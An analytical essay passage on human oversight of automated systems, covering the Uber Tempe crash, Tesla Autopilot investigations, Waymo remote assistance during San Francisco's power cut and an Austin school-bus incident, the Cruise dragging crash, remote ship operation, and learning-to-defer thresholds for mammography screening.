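The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its own system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are optimistic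 because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that a standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down considerably.

### What the operator was doing, and what Uber knew

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. Footage from a camera inside the car shows that she had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

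The backup driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events, but its records show no such activity. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she was instead looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

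The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It therefore named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

Uber had made that failure more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people are bad at watching a machine for long stretches when it mostly works. The company told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent. This left even an attentive operator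 very little time to act.

Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road, because every car had a camera pointed at them. Managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, in the eleven months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissing nine and retraining nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

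Uber later brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The timing of such an alert is critical, because an alert three seconds into Vasquez's last glance would have left her about three seconds before impact, while one after five seconds would have left her only one.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR reported. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

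### Tesla's Autopilot

Vasquez was a trained employee whose company could monitor her. Tesla sells ordinary drivers systems that need the same supervision from the person at the wheel. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) adds tasks such as changing lanes and responding to traffic lights. Despite their names, both require the driver to watch the road all the time.

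In August 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of crashes, including some at scenes where emergency crews were working. It widened the investigation in June 2022 to examine whether Autopilot's design undermined drivers' supervision of the system. NHTSA collected more crash data, tested cars, compared Tesla with other manufacturers and consulted specialists in how people use machines.

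NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault, 131 because the evidence was unclear and 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged, among other exclusions, which left 467. NHTSA found that in 211 crashes the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. An attentive driver would have had time to respond, according to the agency's findings quoted by InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars. At least 13 of the crashes in the investigation were fatal.

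These counts cannot show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they do not include how far people drove with it. In many of the crashes, as in Tempe, neither the car nor the person supposed to be watching responded to something in front of the car. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, leaving a "critical safety gap" that led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported that the agency also criticised the name.

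Tesla says it tells drivers to pay attention and that its cars regularly remind them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. On this view, the driver is responsible for what happens. The cars do give these warnings, but when Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, it acknowledged in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", according to NHTSA.

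The recall was a software update that added checks on drivers' attention when they switched on Autosteer (the steering part of Autopilot), used it outside motorway-type roads, or approached traffic lights or stop signs. According to the recall, as quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. Another change let drivers switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the control, presumably to make them less likely to mistake one mode for another.

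NHTSA closed its investigation in 2024 and immediately opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. It noted that the single pull was not the default setting. Drivers had to find it in a menu and could switch it on or off even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks after releasing them, and had issued separate updates for problems that the agency had identified before the recall but that the recall did not cover. A safety measure that the driver can turn off, or that the manufacturer can adjust remotely, is hard to evaluate because it may soon change.

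Juries have also had to decide how much blame belongs to the design. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida, using Autopilot, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a junction and struck a parked vehicle and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, noting in particular that he had been pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

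### Full Self-Driving in 2026

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD, which covers 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese news report. This is the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. It is concerned that FSD may not recognise when glare, fog or similar conditions have impaired its view, and so may not warn the driver. The agency had identified nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal.

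A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It began with 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which carried a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In June 2026 NHTSA also began looking into a crash in Texas in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). His statement doesn't establish that the system was on or that it caused the crash.

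Red lights show why supervision is hard even for attentive drivers. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² must start braking 46 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in time by braking hard at 7 m/s², but only until the car is 20 metres away. The driver therefore has about 1.6 seconds to realise that the car isn't going to stop and to hit the brake. Drivers could step in earlier as a precaution, but there would be little point in having the system if they did that at every red light.

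### Checking that the driver is watching

Cars have two main ways to monitor drivers. The older one uses a sensor in the steering system to measure torque, or twisting force. A hand resting on the wheel usually applies a little torque, so the car warns the driver if it detects none for a while. The method is cheap, but it can't tell whether the driver is watching the road, because people can hold the wheel while reading a phone. InsideEVs recalled that owners of older Teslas could get around the check by wedging an orange into the wheel.

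The alternative is a camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes. It would have caught Vasquez looking away from the road. But owners have defeated Tesla's cabin camera by covering it with a folded banknote or wearing sunglasses, according to Soha. US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary in 2026 after NBC News found dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. He also objected to a message telling drowsy drivers to stay focused while using FSD, which a tired driver could take as a suggestion to switch it on. A car that detects drowsiness should probably suggest a rest stop.

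Cameras also cannot detect whether the driver knows what to watch for. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of cars with driver assistance, 12 of them Tesla drivers. Because the cars did not explain their behaviour, the owners had worked out their own theories. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that his car would avoid an obstacle only if it looked like a traffic cone. The owners used these theories to decide when to trust the system, but had no good way to check them. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common such theories are, but they are a natural result of asking people to supervise a neural network whose decisions are not explained.

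UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets rules for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and strengthen the warnings if they have no effect. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. Manufacturers may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. The United States has no equivalent type approval, so NHTSA has to find a defect after the cars are on the road.

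The main dispute about the regulation in 2026 is over manoeuvres that the system starts itself, such as overtaking a slow lorry. The first version required the driver to order or confirm a lane change. An amendment then allowed systems to start manoeuvres themselves on motorways, and the dispute is now over whether to go further. Supporters argue that confirming every manoeuvre is tedious and that people soon do it without looking. Opponents argue that drivers who order a lane change have already thought about it and can check the mirror first, but if the car starts one unprompted, they have to work out what it is doing while it is already moving sideways. The second argument seems stronger on ordinary roads, where the next lane may contain a cyclist or oncoming traffic.

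### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to keep the driver involved instead of checking from time to time that they are still there. In shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, and each can sense what the other is doing. In the usual arrangement, the car steers until the driver intervenes, then gives up control completely.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared steering with the all-or-nothing system in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. Each completed four trials with each system. In every trial, the automation at some point steered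 towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers recorded steering forces, reaction times and how close the car came to a collision. After each trial, participants rated their sense of control, responsibility and cooperation from 1 to 10.

Participants reacted faster with shared steering, and their peak steering force was lower. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, although this difference was less certain (p = 0.03). Shared steering made no clear difference to how smoothly they drove or how much their steering conflicted with the car's.

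The improvement in reaction time may be partly due to how it was measured. With shared steering, timing stopped when the driver's force first opposed the car's, which can happen almost as soon as the car pulls against hands already on the wheel. With the all-or-nothing system, timing stopped when the driver took over. The longer time to collision is better evidence that shared steering helped, because it measures the outcome directly.

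The participants' feelings were a poor guide to how they drove. The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour, which was that people felt the car understood them less when they had to steer against it. Contrary to the prediction, those who reacted more slowly tended to report more control. A carmaker therefore cannot show that drivers are in control by asking whether they feel in control.

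George and colleagues treat the results as a trial of their method, and neither system was state of the art. The participants also knew the automation might fail. They drove for only about 14 minutes, too short a time to become bored, so the study cannot show whether shared steering would keep a driver attentive on the 73rd lap.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what tends to happen after accidents like these. The nearest person takes the blame for an automated system's failure, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over without notice.

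The Tempe prosecution fits the pattern. The only person prosecuted was the operator, who had not written the software, chosen to switch off Volvo's emergency braking or decided that one person could do two jobs. But the pattern also requires that she had little control, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A show had also been streaming on her phone for the whole trip, so her mind had not simply wandered after hours of trying to pay attention.

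The disagreement is about what counts as control. Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching, but she had much less control over the conditions that made an operator likely to stop watching. Uber caught 18 of her colleagues using phones despite making few checks, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to her. Punishing one operator might deter others, but the second operator and the real-time camera that Uber added later probably did more to prevent another crash. It seems fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible but unfair that she was the only one prosecuted.

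Tesla's case fits the idea less well, at least in the United States. The company has told drivers they are responsible, but the regulator treated drivers' misuse of Autopilot as foreseeable and obtained a recall, and the Miami jury held Tesla partly liable. Drivers have fared worse in criminal law. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR describes this as probably the first felony case of its kind. Civil courts can divide fault by percentages and make a company pay its share, but a manslaughter charge requires a defendant, and the driver is the easiest one to identify.

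## Driverless taxis and the people who help them from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When its software can't reliably determine what to do, the car can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. The industry calls this remote assistance. It transfers less control than a takeover in a private car, because the remote worker makes one decision and hardly ever steers.

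### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of roadworks with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car prompts a remote assistant to say which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the request. The assistant can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path around an obstacle. The software checks the proposed path before following it and can reject it.

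In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and others give details of when cars request help. According to Waymo, a car contacts an assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if its software could proceed confidently without help. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. Assistants wait in a pool, take the next request and return to the pool, usually within seconds, rather than watching the cars for problems. As with takeover requests, a car may never request help if its software makes a mistake with high confidence.

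While it waits, the car keeps processing its sensor data, and in the vast majority of cases the software works out what to do before the assistant replies. If the connection fails, Waymo says, the car can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires that a missing reply never affect the safety of the lorry, which would pull off the motorway by itself. That seems the right standard for any such system, but it is demanding because the car has to be safe both while it waits and after it stops waiting.

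### Why assistants rarely steer

Delay is the main reason remote assistants advise the car instead of steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay between car and assistant at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Someone steering from abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 50 km/h the car covers seven metres in that half-second, before counting the person's reaction time. These figures are medians, and Waymo's letter does not give the worst case, which Markey had also requested. A dropped connection would be worse, since it would leave a remotely steered car with no driver. Advice, such as an answer about traffic cones, can arrive a second late without doing harm, provided the software checks that the scene has not changed.

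Some companies make an exception for very low speeds. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first adopted, let a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposed while standing still, or ask it to move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h after an emergency stop, but did not let the operator drive.

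Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, so each assistant covers about 340 miles of driving an hour on average. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence and learn American road rules. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and other complicated events. The extra tenth of a second of delay from working overseas makes little difference when an assistant is answering a question about traffic cones, though politicians have objected to the overseas staff in particular. The number of assistants matters more, at least when many cars need help at the same time.

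### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they also sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm the choice, a precaution the company introduced early in its service. That evening the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them. Cars waited at junctions, and Waymo eventually suspended its service in the city.

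A little arithmetic shows how fast this kind of queue can grow. Suppose that λ requests arrive each minute and that c assistants each need s minutes to answer one. Together they can answer c/s requests a minute. If λ is larger than that, then after t minutes

cars waiting = (λ − c/s) · t

and the newest car in the queue will wait for that number divided by c/s. Ten assistants who need half a minute per answer can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening with 12 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises that to 30, ten more cars join the queue every minute, and after a quarter of an hour 150 cars are waiting and the newest faces a delay of seven and a half minutes. Once requests fall back to 12 a minute, the queue still takes almost 19 minutes to clear.

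With two more assistants, 90 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes instead of 150. If the cars requested help a fifth less often, only 60 would be waiting. The model is crude because it leaves out two effects of waiting. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but it also blocks the cars behind it, and their software must then handle a jammed junction.

These figures are invented, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received. It says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute over eleven hours. If every crossing had taken a full minute of an assistant's time, eleven assistants could have handled them, so the average load doesn't explain the backlog. Either the requests bunched together, as Waymo's phrase "concentrated spike" suggests, or each took far longer than usual in the gridlock. Some of the 70 assistants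 were presumably also busy with other cities.

One assistant for 43 cars is enough on most days because cars run into trouble at different times. But a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. The cost C of handing a decision to a person, in the switching rule given earlier, then depends on how many other cars are doing the same, which no single car can observe.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Just over 800 cars had entered the area between noon and 11 pm, so some stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting each stop as a car. Staff or emergency crews had to remove a car by hand after at least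 63 of the stops, about 4%. In the other cases, the car eventually drove on.

Still, the delays hampered emergency crews. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymo cars got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. City dispatchers rang Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The people who could have cleared the cars were hard to reach for the same reason the cars were stuck. This account is probably incomplete, since the city told the state regulator, in comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, that its records could not fully show the effect on emergency crews.

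Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is partly right, but the software decides how often to ask for help, and Waymo has admitted that it set up those checks for a smaller operation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises a more basic problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A car at SAE Level 4 is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, and Smith has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as one. It is hard to call the risk minimal when a car is stopped in the middle of a junction, waiting for somebody to answer, with an ambulance behind it.

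Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. It wouldn't tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Judging by the arithmetic, reducing the cars' requests for help is more effective than adding staff, but it also means that the software makes more decisions unchecked. This seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, since Waymo says its cars have crossed thousands of them without incident. It will not help much in an earthquake, when the cars may have to ask about things that nobody at Waymo has anticipated.

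### The school bus in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, the answer came promptly and was wrong.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Texas on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped shortly before eight in the morning to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in that situation. The Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped first, but three ordinary cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another ordinary car went by before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. One more car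 followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had therefore operated correctly until it sent a request for help. The assistant's answer probably led to the violation, although in March the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. It also had not explained why the assistant gave that answer. Distance seems an unlikely explanation, since the assistant was in the United States and the car was standing still.

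Waymo stresses that its software can reject bad advice. In this case it did not, and it is worth asking how much weight a single "No" deserves. Say the software is 90% sure that the signals are on, and assistants get such questions wrong once in a hundred times (both numbers are made up). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are on after a "No" is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

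An 8% chance of driving past a bus that is loading children is far too high, because a mistaken "No" could kill a child, while a mistaken "Yes" only makes the car wait another minute. A sensible design would let one assistant keep the car where it is but require a second opinion, or agreement from the software, before the car moves. Waymo has not published how its software combines an assistant's answer with its own estimate, so it may already do some of this for other questions.

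Waymo told Markey in its letter that it immediately decertifies staff who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. It also measures staff on both correctness and handling time, which could conflict when the video is unclear. Retraining one assistant is reasonable, but the next one will still have the same few seconds to answer the same yes-or-no question.

The remote assistant's answer cannot explain every case in Austin, because the school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars over the problem. The January case came a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

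### The Cruise crash

A driverless car needs a safe default for when remote help doesn't arrive or there is no time to request it. In cars with a driver, this default is the minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a stop. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that a default can injure someone.

A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath it. It then moved off again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

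The following month, Cruise explained the second movement in a filing to recall 950 cars. The software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. After a minor crash of that kind, clearing the lane is usually sensible because a stationary car may cause another crash, so the software tried to do that. It did all this within seconds, without waiting for a remote assistant to look at the scene.

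Stopping or pulling over can be dangerous, though people sometimes describe it as safe by definition. Pulling over requires driving, which depends on the same sensors and software that may have just failed. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, whereas the Waymo cars in the power cut should have got out of the way. No single default would have been right in both cases, so the car needs some way to tell them apart, or a person who can do it in time.

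NTSB investigators describe a better sequence in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car hit a school pupil, who suffered minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant rang the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. However, Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars are supposed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an assistant's confirmation. Pulling over without confirmation is safe only if the software reliably detects a person under or against the car, which Cruise's software failed to do.

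California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said it did so partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

### Ships that need a captain on shore

Remote operators of ships face a slower version of the same problem. Most shore centres now assign one operator to each vessel, but companies would like a small team to supervise many vessels. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) review the evidence on how quickly operators can take over. A first experiment with highly automated inland vessels suggested that takeovers would need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Surveys suggest that takeovers on conventional merchant ships would need minutes, including the walk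 to the controls. Another study found that operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and that having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected the outcome.

Their own system tries to keep the vessel safe during that gap. A fast monitor raises the alarm when the camera shows something unusual. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, then receives the camera image with a few numbered paths drawn on it, all of them over open water. It picks one cautious path or tells the vessel to hold its position. The operator can override it with a joystick at any moment. The system uses such a model because some hazards depend on what an object means. Ordinary collision-avoidance software can steer around a floating object, but it does not recognise that a certain flag means divers are in the water.

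Christensen and colleagues tested the model on 40 harbour scenes and compared its choices with what people judged best. The model did better than simple rules based only on geometry, such as keeping to the current course, and it kept the vessel further from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds understood the scenes almost as well as slower ones. A ten-second delay is tolerable for a slow boat in a harbour but would be far too long in a car. The researchers then ran the full sequence of alert, fallback and human override in a single trial on the water.

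Forty still images and one live run can show that the idea works, but they are too few to show how often it fails. The team also tried out the operator's display in what they call a formative study, one meant to improve the design. They used a single vessel throughout, so they did not test whether one person could supervise several this way. The approach addresses the fault in the Cruise crash, because the fallback depends on what is in front of the vessel. However, it shifts the risk to the model, which will choose the wrong fallback if it misreads the scene.

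### Who answers for a car with no driver

California has responded to the power cut mainly by regulating how companies deal with emergency services. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, required companies to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions in these rules also have a start date of 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology law. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that when officials declare an area off limits, companies have two minutes after getting the message to direct their cars to leave.

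The same rules set requirements for the licensing qualifications, permits and training of remote drivers and assistants. They also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised, which should make the next mass stoppage easier to study. Training might have helped in Austin, but it would have done little in San Francisco, where there were too few assistants to handle the requests. Regulators could better test for such a shortage by making each company show how long its cars wait when, say, a quarter of the fleet requests help within ten minutes. Waymo discloses its total number of assistants but treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

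Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded from the companies' replies that safety practices vary widely across the country, and criticised how little the companies disclose. Some of the secrecy may be commercially justified, but outsiders cannot judge whether 70 assistants are enough without knowing how often cars request help and how long they wait for it.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the car who is in a position to take the controls is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but they must take over when it issues a transition demand, and they keep duties such as insuring it. A car that travels without a user-in-charge must have a licensed operator, a company responsible for dealing with problems during the journey. A separate body, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible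 for the way the car drives, and will often be the manufacturer or the software developer.

The Act also limits the role of remote staff. A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company could therefore have assistants who answer questions, as Waymo does, but it could not put a car on the road that needs someone in an office to watch it and take control. This sensibly rules out a remote version of the safety driver's job in Tempe.

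If the San Francisco stoppage happened in London under this regime, the licensed operator would be the obvious company to hold to account, and it could less easily blame an individual assistant. The Act leaves much of the detail of operator licensing to later regulations, so how strict the regime will be depends on them. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

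## Cancer screening: software that refers doubtful scans to a doctor

Waymo's cars contact a person for help mainly in situations that their software classes as ambiguous. Breast screening programmes could divide their work in a similar way, because software can score each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for how likely it is to show cancer. In Germany two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports only about six cancers per 1,000 women screened there. Software that reliably cleared the healthy scans would leave radiologists more time for the doubtful ones. It hardly matters how much warning the doctor gets, since scans can wait. The results depend on which scans the software handles without a doctor and on how well the doctor reads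 the rest.

### The reject option and learning to defer

Deferral means passing a single case to a person who will probably decide it better. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in research on character recognition published from 1957 onwards. His machine could give no answer, which researchers now call the reject option. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for no answer, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, that probability must be at least 90%.

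Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every scan the software refers to a doctor. That is reasonable if the doctor is equally reliable on all the referred scans, but doctors find some scans harder than others, and these may be the same scans the software fails on.

A system that learns to defer trains on the person's past decisions as well as on the right answers, so it can keep a difficult case if the person would probably do even worse. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) compared this approach with ordinary rejection for three types of decision-maker. The model that had learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral. The best models also did better than either the decision-maker or a standard classifier alone.

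Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. Their system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether to pass the case to the expert. Training needs only a sample of the expert's decisions. The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes that the software and the expert make together, but standard training methods cannot do this directly because a count of mistakes changes in whole-number jumps. Mozannar and Sontag derived a smooth substitute that generalises the usual training objective for classifiers, and showed that it is consistent. This roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute also minimises the mistakes.

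Later work adds a fee for asking. In the set-up of *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), "defer" is one more possible answer alongside the ordinary labels, and choosing it can cost

c(x, y) = α · 1[expert is wrong] + β

where x is the scan, y is the true diagnosis, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the expert gets this scan wrong and 0 otherwise. α is the weight of the expert's mistake and β is the fee. If the software's own mistakes cost 1, it should defer when

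α · P(expert is wrong | x) + β < P(software is wrong | x)

This applies the general switching rule to one scan at a time. The set-up treats the expert as a "fixed predictor", whose accuracy does not depend on what the software does. Experiments with doctors give some reason to doubt this assumption.

### Working out the thresholds

A missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall, in which a healthy woman comes back for more tests. Suppose that a missed cancer costs 1000, a needless recall 10 and a doctor's reading 1. Suppose also that the doctor has a sensitivity of 85% (they catch 85 of every 100 cancers) and a specificity of 95% (they correctly clear 95 of every 100 healthy women). All of these numbers are invented. If the probability of cancer on a given scan is p, the software has three options:

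- Clearing the scan alone costs 1000p on average.
- Recalling the woman without a reading costs 10(1 − p).
- Referring the scan to the doctor costs 1 + 0.15 × 1000p + 0.05 × 10(1 − p), which simplifies to 1.5 + 149.5p.

Clearing a scan is better than referring it when p is below 1.5/850.5, or about 0.18%, and recalling the patient is better than referring the scan when p is above 8.5/159.5, or about 5.3%. The software should refer scans with p in between.

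Recalling a woman without a doctor's opinion can make sense even when she is about 95% likely to be healthy, because the doctor also makes mistakes. Take 1,000 scans, each with a 10% probability of cancer. Recalling all these women means 900 needless recalls, at a cost of 9,000. Referring the scans to a doctor costs about 16,450 in total: 1,000 for the readings, about 450 for needless recalls, and 15,000 for the 15 of the 100 cancers that the doctor misses.

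The thresholds therefore depend heavily on the doctor:

| Doctor's sensitivity | Doctor's specificity | Clear alone below | Recall alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 85% | 95% | 0.18% | 5.3% |
| 44% | 95% | 0.34% | 1.5% |

If the doctor is perfect, referral carries a fixed penalty of 1 and the thresholds are those of Chow's rule. The software then refers nearly every scan that isn't obviously healthy. It should decide more scans by itself when the doctor is less accurate.

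The last row is close to a real measurement. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software on 115,973 scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The first reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%, compared with 54.1% and 94.3% for the software. Both sensitivities are low partly because the evaluation followed the women for 39 months, so a cancer that appeared three years later could count as a miss even if nobody could have seen it on the scan. A hospital needs to decide what counts as a missed cancer before setting thresholds.

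Whether the software should refer a scan also depends on the value of the radiologist's time. If the time for one reading were worth more than about 7.9 in the original example, the software should never refer anything, because either clearing or recalling the patient would always be better than asking a radiologist. This time is especially valuable in a hospital short of radiologists, even if salaries haven't changed, because each reading takes time from another patient.

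### When the probabilities are wrong

The thresholds work only if the software's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose the software gives 10,000 scans a cancer probability of 0.15% each and clears them all. At that rate it would miss 15 cancers, but if the true probability is 0.6%, it misses 60. A doctor with the accuracy in the example would have found 51 of those. Clearing the scans costs 60,000, while referring them would have cost about 24,000, including the extra readings and needless recalls.

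Overestimating the probability of cancer is less costly but still harmful. If the software gives 1,000 scans a probability of 6% when the true figure is 2%, it recalls all 1,000 women, of whom 980 are healthy. A doctor would have recalled only about 49 of the healthy women but missed three of the 20 cancers. The total cost is 9,800 when the software recalls everyone, compared with about 4,500 if a doctor had read the scans.

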